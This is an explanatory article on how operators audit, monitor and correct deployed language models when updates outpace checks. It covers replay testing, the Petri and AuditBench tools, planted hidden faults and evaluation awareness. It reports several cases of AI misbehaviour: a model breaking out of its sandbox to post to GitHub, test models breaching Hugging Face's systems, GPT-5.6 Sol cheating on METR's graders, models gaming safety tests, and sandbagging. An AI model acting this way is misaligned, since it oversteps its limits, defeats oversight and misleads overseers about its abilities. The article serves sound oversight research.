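# Changing and overseeing deployed AI systems when there is no time for a full audit

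## What operators run and why checking falls behind

Chatbots and coding assistants with millions of users run on large language models, which produce text and are trained on data instead of being programmed by hand. A product's operator is the organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. This is usually the model's developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but sometimes it is a customer that has built its own product on a developer's model. Operators change their products every few weeks, sometimes every few days, and any change can alter behaviour in ways nobody intended. A thorough check often takes longer than the time between changes, so operators only partly understand what they are running.

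Before a change, an operator runs evaluations, which are fixed tests that score a model on a known question or risk. Sometimes the operator also runs an audit, a systematic search for unwanted behaviour, including behaviour nobody has thought to test for. Both can find regressions, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it. A careful operator then uses a staged release, applying the change to a small share of traffic first, while monitors (automated checks of live activity) raise alerts. If something goes wrong, the operator starts with containment, which means taking immediate steps to limit harm before anyone understands the cause. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version, and a postmortem is a written account of what failed and what will change. Most of these steps require people to make judgements, often from transcripts, which are the full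 records of a conversation or task. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when other evidence contradicts it.

### The layers and who can change them

The model is only one part of what people use. The deployed system has five layers.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine its responses | The developer, or anyone running their own copy of a model with published weights |
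| System prompt | Standing text instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Whoever builds the product, developer or customer |
| Harness | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and settings | Whoever builds the product; users can often override a setting |
| Serving software | The programs and servers that run the model and route requests to it | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
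| Safeguards | Filters that block or reroute risky requests and responses | Mostly the developer; a customer can add its own |

The harness turns a model into an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by using tools. It is also easy to break. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a harness bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Customers who used the same models directly, through the interface that Anthropic sells to other software companies, were unaffected.

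Serving software can also degrade a model's answers in ways that are hard to see. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and in August 2025 three separate faults in its serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one fault that sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long documents and another that occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Safeguards can also differ when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. An audit of one does not establish how the other will behave.

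A customer that builds on someone else's model controls little beyond the prompt and the harness. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the documentation and contracts of six providers and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

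### How a new version comes out of training

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. Most of a product's character comes from post-training, the further training that shapes how the model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT in detail. Staff start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely.

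In simplified form, the rating is a weighted sum:

reward = a × correctness + b × safety + c × user approval + …

Staff choose the signals and the coefficients a, b and c. The resulting behaviour is whatever scored well, and nobody writes it explicitly into the model. Adding a signal also dilutes the existing ones, so an update meant to improve one thing can weaken control over another.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates it. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went through five major updates of this kind in its first year. One of them, in April 2025, combined adjustments that had each looked beneficial but together made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's review at the time consisted of fixed test sets, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users.

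### Why nobody can simply look

An engineer who wants to know what ordinary software will do can read its code. The Claude Code bug was of this readable kind. The program should have cleared old reasoning once, after a session had sat idle for an hour, and it went on clearing it at every later turn. Once Anthropic's engineers had found the faulty logic they could account for the forgetfulness and repetition that users had reported. (Readable does not mean easy: the bug had passed human and automated code review, and confirming the cause took over a week.)

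A model produces a response through arithmetic over billions of numbers, called weights, many of which also affect responses on unrelated subjects. No line in the weights corresponds to "flatter the user". Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internals, can identify some patterns that go with particular concepts or behaviours, but they cannot yet turn a set of weights into a list of what the model will do. This is one reason the assurance methods of older industries transfer poorly to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training runs continue, but concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

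Operators therefore test the system on a sample of requests. Users can write in any language, supply any document and continue conversations that are hours long, so no test set can list every combination. Suppose testers draw 200 requests at random from live traffic, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first. The chance that the sample contains no affected request is 0.992^200, or about 20%. If the fault affects one request in 10,000, that chance rises to 98%.

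Bigger samples help with that arithmetic, but somebody still has to recognise the fault. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems of August 2025 partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and still produced a passable answer. Most test sets are also built from situations their writers thought of, not drawn at random from live traffic. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression from the line that capped the length of Claude Code's answers. Only a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one of them.

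Safeguards can also prevent outside testers from measuring the model itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their results therefore combined Fable 5's answers with refusals and Opus 4.8's answers.

### Two ways for an audit to come too late

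When people say that a system cannot be audited in time, they may mean that the operator will replace the version being audited before the audit ends, so the findings will describe a version nobody uses any more. Or they may mean that the version will stay in use and cause harm before the findings arrive.

Facchini's experiment shows how quickly models can be replaced. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the makers of two models had retired them, and the hosting service used for the audit no longer offered a third. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name. On identical prompts, its preference for graduates of elite universities was about four fifths as large as before (0.37 standard deviations, down from 0.47). A rerun five weeks later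 gave 0.38, which makes a one-day fluke less likely, but Facchini could not identify the cause and had too few repeat runs to estimate normal variation.

Google made the quickest replacement. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later, on 8 October, began answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but nothing in the responses showed that the model had changed. Operators could not fully rely on promised notice periods either, since OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement when their own documentation promised six.

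In the same data, though, the preference for elite graduates appeared in all sixteen test runs, across five providers and both years. A broad tendency that many models share can outlast any one of them, so an audit that establishes such a tendency keeps some of its value. Its findings on the exact size and form of the effect go out of date. DeepSeek's older model, for instance, showed the preference mainly in how much money it gave, while the newer one showed it mainly in whom it funded.

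Operators change the outer layers more often than they change the model. The Claude Code account lists six changes between 4 March and 20 April 2026, three of them reversals or fixes. The longest gap between changes was 22 days, and every other gap was shorter than two weeks, which is about how long outside testers get before a release. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*: two weeks for the evaluation organisation METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, roughly one week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A finding at that point can delay a release,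 but there is little time to repair anything.

Academic publication is slower still. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined forty records and found that the newest model studied was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. The sample was hand-picked, and the figure measures only delay, since an old study of a lasting mechanism may still be right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that audit findings can become outdated within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

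Faults can do harm before anyone finds them, and those of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the delays. The lower reasoning default in Claude Code lasted 34 days, the harness bug 15 and the capped answers four. The routing error of August 2025 ran for 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. Complaints began early that month, but engineers could not distinguish them from the usual ones until late August.

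### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the general argument long before language models, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but worried about how long that would take. If the machine finishes its task before anyone understands its method, human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Machines that learn make this worse. The checkers programs of the day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener thought that such techniques left designers and operators without an effective grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions.

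Wiener argued that people steer by acting, observing the effect and correcting, so the power to intervene is useless without information about when to use it. He compared the lack of such information to ataxia, in which a patient whose muscles may be sound cannot stand because they send back no sense of where the limbs are. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his plainest example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

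Wiener advised people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it if its actions would be too fast and irrevocable to interfere with. Operators cannot be quite sure, for the reasons above. But most of what a chatbot does is not irrevocable in this sense, because the operator can switch it off and its next answer can be better than the last. In those cases, anyone can work out how much harm a late correction would allow.

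### Counting the affected responses

The basic formula multiplies the rate of bad responses by the time they go on:

affected responses = requests per hour × share affected × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to repair)

Detection time starts when the fault goes live, even if no one complains until later. Decision time covers the debate over whether the problem is real and what to do about it. Repair time ends when the last affected server is running a version without the fault.

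If a service handles 1 million requests an hour, a fault that affects 1% of responses spoils 10,000 an hour. If the operator takes 48 hours to detect the fault, 12 to decide what to do and 12 to repair it, the fault lasts 72 hours and spoils 720,000 responses. Halving the detection time reduces this to 48 hours and 480,000 responses, the same as if the operator decided and repaired instantly. Cutting repair from 12 hours to one reduces it only to 61 hours and 610,000 responses. In this example, faster detection helps more than faster repair because detection takes up most of the 72 hours.

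The share of requests affected by a real fault can change over time. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how servers shared the load raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. On a service with 1 million requests an hour, that would be a rise from 8,000 bad responses an hour to 160,000. When the share changes like this, the operator has to calculate the number of bad responses for each hour and add them up. A day's delay late in the fault can lead to more bad responses than a week's delay early on.

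A count of responses also doesn't show how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some were affected much more than others, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. The formula gives every response equal weight, which suits a chatbot better than an agent that can reach other computers. In the July 2026 incident acknowledged in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, models under internal test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

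## Auditing a model in the time available

An operator that wants to release a new version next week has only a few days to audit it. In that time, its auditors can run existing tests, replay old conversations through the new model, use other AI models to probe it, examine its weights and have experts test it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) groups the company's methods into static evaluations for known risks, observation of behaviour during training and deployment (which includes replay), and adversarial auditing. OpenAI presents each as partial, with its own blind spots. It makes sense to start with the methods that need the least staff time, because experts can use the results to decide where to look.

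### Fixed evaluations

An evaluation consists of a set of prompts, a way of running the model on them, and a grader. The grader is either a program that checks for a correct answer or a second model that follows written grading instructions. The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same prompts and compares the scores. Because the prompts already exist, this takes little besides computing time, and the auditor only needs to be able to send messages to the model.

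Suppose the old version fails 2% of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 3%. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the one-point rise could easily be chance. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error halves and the same rise is hard to attribute to chance. An operator that runs fifty evaluations at once can also expect two or three to cross the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

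Fixed evaluations find only the problems that someone thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one experiment it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so evaluations designed around shorter tasks were unlikely to reveal what a more persistent model would do.

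### Replaying past traffic

Replay uses prompts from real users, so it depends less on a test writer's imagination. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the procedure. Staff take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, delete the model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new ones. Staff use the resulting rates as a forecast, which they can check against live traffic after release.

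OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made them retrospectively for the other versions. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of roughly ten, which is large enough to hide a serious regression or falsely indicate one. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially after release, replay still predicted the new rate better than OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts did, and better than assuming the old rate would continue.

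Replay would also have caught the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the period. In this behavior, which the company calls calculator hacking, the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The result is encouraging, but one case is weak evidence that replay would catch the next new kind of misalignment.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and web pages they used have since changed. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' agent sessions to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave, it had another model imitate the tools' responses. In an early version, the imitated sessions passed for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. The share rose to 49.5% after OpenAI gave the imitating model a copy of the code from the time of the sessions, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections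 to outside services.

All this requires stored conversations, which developers have and outsiders mostly lack. When OpenAI instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor can therefore run a rougher version of the test, and a customer that has kept logs of its own product can replay those. Replaying past conversations cannot cover uses that people have not yet found for a more capable model. OpenAI also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so the method may miss problems that build up over many turns. However, the company's preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

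### What a clean result rules out

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Every method that samples has a floor of this kind. If a fault affects a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly drawn tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the fault's rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

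After 10,000 clean tests, the rate of faulty conversations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or up to 30,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, and even then there could be up to 100 faulty conversations a day. At one minute each, 3 million tests take 50,000 hours. A thousand copies of the model running in parallel would finish in about two days, while a person reading at the same pace would need 25 years of full-time work.

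The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the grader misses nothing. If the grader catches only half of the faults, the bound doubles to 6/n, and 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 60,000 faulty conversations a day. Ten rewordings of one prompt provide less evidence than ten independent tests. If the tests leave out a whole kind of use, they put no bound on the fault rate for that use.

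Finding one failure in the 10,000 tests raises the bound only modestly, to about 4.7 in 10,000. The failure is mainly useful as an example, because the auditor can look for more like it. Targeted tests can lower the bound much further than random ones, but the auditor has to suspect the right topic first. Suppose a fault arises only in conversations about medication, which make up one conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them. If the auditor instead runs 10,000 tests on medication alone and finds no failures, the bound across the whole service falls from 30,000 faulty conversations a day to 30.

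### Setting a model to probe a model

Auditors can get suspicions quickly by having an AI agent look for problems. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, has been part of the company's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The human auditor starts with seed instructions, each a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor agent turns each seed into a scenario, plays the user, invents tools for the target model and makes up their results. Anthropic's diagram of the process shows that the agent can also roll a conversation back to try another approach, or write the opening words of the target's reply. A judge model then scores each transcript, so people can read the most interesting ones and revise the scenarios.

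Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version of Petri, which the company develops with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. This version includes over 170 ready-made seeds, so an auditor can begin at once, and needs little more than the ability to send messages and set the system prompt. Anthropic's Bloom, a related tool, generates evaluations from seeds to measure a chosen behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bloom's makers validated it on only a small set of models with implanted faults.

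The weak points are the seeds and the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's default seeds lean towards high-stakes sabotage. An auditor worried about bad medical advice would have to write new ones. The target may also detect that a scenario is invented, which can change its behaviour.

### Expert testing and inspection of internals

A subject expert can recognise a strange answer without having predicted it. Expert testers give the model real work without a fixed procedure, follow up anything odd, and turn whatever recurs into a test that others can run at scale. What they can find depends heavily on their access. For its examination of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, its raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Without such a version, testers may end up measuring refusals, as happened to several organisations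 with Claude Fable 5.

Experts are scarce, though. Five of them, each reading 100 transcripts a day, would finish 2,500 in a working week. Even if none of those had a fault, the service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 120,000 faulty ones a day by the 3/n rule. Experts' time is better spent judging what the automated methods flag and trying things that no automated method has tried.

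Inspecting a model's internals requires its weights, so for most commercial products only the developer can do it. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks activations down into features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. In steering, the auditor adds a chosen pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honesty, and compares the model's replies with and without it.

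All of this takes time to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of such tools too long and noisy for an auditing agent to use, and they built several stages of filtering for two of the tools. A developer that has the tools ready can apply them to a new version within days, but one that starts building them when the version arrives probably cannot.

### Planted faults

Researchers test whether auditors catch real problems by training a fault into a model, training the model to hide it, and having people who do not know what the fault is try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), one group trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the automated rater that scores responses during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and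 analysis of the training data.

Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that the fourth team had no access to the training data and concludes that success relied heavily on that access. Because only one team failed, luck or skill could also explain the difference. The suggestion is still useful to an operator with little time, because it knows which data went into its latest update and can start by reading that. Outside auditors often can only exchange messages with the model. In another game, which Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, such access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

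Games with human teams are hard to repeat because auditors are busy and a team can't play again once it has learned the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, one of 14 faults. The faults included flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers implanted each fault in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a more effective method for half of them and a less effective one for the rest. These combinations produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

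In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model. After writing 25,000 tokens, roughly 19,000 words, the investigator named ten possible faults. The run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The experiment included 16 runs for each combination of a model and one of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the fault |
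|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies with preset opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all take the target out of its usual role, where its training to conceal the fault applies most directly. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the fault in the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, who might never have appeared in a random sample of ordinary traffic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions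 with weaker concealment training.

The gains came when a helper model generated a varied set of inputs and ran them all, which is what "batches" means in the table. When the investigator had to devise its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator perform worse. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often and pursued concerns that Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. In another case, the summaries clearly described a model that grew more cheerful as a conversation went on, but the investigator labelled this sycophancy.

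Tools that read the model's internals helped with some targets but lowered success on others. Where the researchers had implanted the fault through documents and used the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. With chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, but batches of replies with preset openings raised it to 15 without any access to the internals.

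How the fault got into the model mattered as much as the choice of tool. The average across tools was 51.3% for faults implanted through documents, with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for faults implanted through conversations, with the stronger training. In the second case, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these cases real faults resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow, deliberate training may leave clearer traces than problems that emerge diffusely.

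The scoring is also generous. An operator would have to check ten suspicions from every run without knowing whether there was a fault to find. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current one may be better at investigating.

The methods struggled with different models, which may be the most useful result for an auditor with little time. In 41 of 64 runs, Petri's summaries led the investigator to discover that a model defers to users' mistakes, compared with 17 runs using chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, chat alone succeeded in 60 runs and Petri's summaries in 37. Repeating one method many times does little to uncover a fault that it hardly ever finds. It is probably better to run several methods without showing one investigator another's conclusions, then pool their suspicions.

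### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour in a test is informative only if it carries over to real use, and models increasingly write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI found that reasoning about tests and oversight increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to near the American level within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that an operator could release a model with too few safeguards because it deliberately underperformed in a test of dangerous abilities, or give autonomous work to a model that had behaved well only when tested.

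*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one shifted its score substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore score badly because it misunderstood the test, or well because it guessed what the test was for.

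A small experiment from the same month points in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a task designed to tempt models to cheat, with and without an opening line announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits Hsu and Arnesen's result because the added line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence.

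Auditors can partly counter a model's ability to recognise tests in two ways. The first is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, which replay does well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts, labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost 100% of conventional evaluations as tests. The second, which requires access to the weights, is to suppress the internal pattern associated with recognising a test and see how the model's behaviour changes. Suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, according to a Claude system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) quoted by the forum writer Igor Ivanov. The rate rose above that of the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. An auditor who can only send messages cannot run this check, and reading the model's reasoning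 only partly replaces it, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the grader. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests used to grade its work.

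METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

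METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes a clean audit hard for an operator to interpret, because the model could have improved or become better at hiding its faults. METR thinks evaluators cannot settle this with a conventional pre-release test and need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

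### How long outsiders get

Tests tied to a release still get only about one to two weeks. METR does not say how many days it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its report on 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared.

Evaluators have gained more time by separating their work from individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning.

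In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its people will work inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. Its team will have access to many old transcripts and at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. A review of the evaluations themselves should stay useful through several model releases.

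OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can redact non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, though the OpenAI Foundation Board's safety committee will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet that pledge.

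The companies in METR's spring assessment could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. METR depends on good working relationships with these companies, and it writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its risk assessment.

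## Choosing which part of the system to change

When an audit or many complaints reveal unwanted behaviour, the operator has to choose where to correct it. If a chatbot gives reckless medical advice, for example, its operator can add a line to the system prompt, change a setting so that the model reasons for longer, block the worst answers with a filter, retrain the model, edit specific knowledge in its weights, or return to the version that ran before the problem began. The speeds in the table are rough and exclude testing, which often takes longer than the change itself.

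| Correction | Speed | How to undo it | Reach | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text | Every conversation in that product | The new line affects situations its writer did not consider |
| Change a setting | Minutes to hours | Restore the old value | Everyone who keeps the default | A gain in one quality costs another, such as accuracy for speed |
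| Add or tighten a filter | Hours to days | Loosen or remove it | Requests and answers that match it | It blocks harmless requests and misses reworded harmful ones |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Go back to the old weights | Every product that uses the model | Unrelated behaviour changes |
| Edit or remove knowledge in the weights | Hours to days, with the tools ready | Go back to the old weights | Every product that uses the model | Related facts become inconsistent; removed knowledge returns |
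| Return to an older version | Minutes to hours, if it still exists | Move forward again | Everything that has changed since | Old faults come back; customers' software may break |

Rolling back to an older version is usually the best first step when trouble starts soon after a known change, because it works even if nobody understands the cause yet. It won't fix a fault that the older version shares, and customers may have adapted to the newer one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial that ran the same programming tasks on several versions of Claude. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A program built to read one version's output can therefore fail after either an upgrade or a rollback.

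A filter is a good first choice when the harm is serious and easy to recognise in the text, as with instructions for making a weapon. It doesn't change the model's tendencies, and a strict filter also blocks legitimate work, as the outside testers of Claude Fable 5 found. Changing a setting is the right first step when that setting controls the trade-off behind the fault. Prompt edits suit problems of tone, length or format, and can limit a problem until a better-trained model is ready. Retraining is worthwhile when the behaviour persists across products and prompts. Editing the weights directly is seldom a good first step with current methods, though an operator may have little choice if it has to remove particular data or dangerous knowledge.

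### Why small changes spread

The model reads the whole system prompt before every reply, so a line written for one situation is present in all the others. Its effect depends on the lines around it and on what the user has written. Training changes weights that different behaviours share, so the developer has to test which behaviours have shifted.

An average score can hide a large drop on a small share of requests. If a prompt edit raises the success rate by one point on 95% of requests and lowers it by 15 points on the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2 points. *CASPER* (2026) therefore proposes an automated way to track regressions by slice, a group of related test cases on which the model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly.

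Even minor rewording can change the format of a model's answers and break the software that reads them, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which recommends automatic format checks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases, including past failures, and running it whenever the model version, prompt, search ranking or underlying documents change. Such a set catches old problems when they return, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not have used one to predict what a few lines of instructions would do to its chatbot Grok in 2025.

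### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had made public. It instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working. The public prompt did help, but it was outsiders who caught the line, and only after it was live.

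The next change, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, went wrong more visibly. Someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and that day Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the episode lasted a few hours and cites Grok's reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

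xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, called the change unauthorised. It said that the new text had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had circumvented the existing review of prompt edits. The company named neither the person nor the exact wording. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

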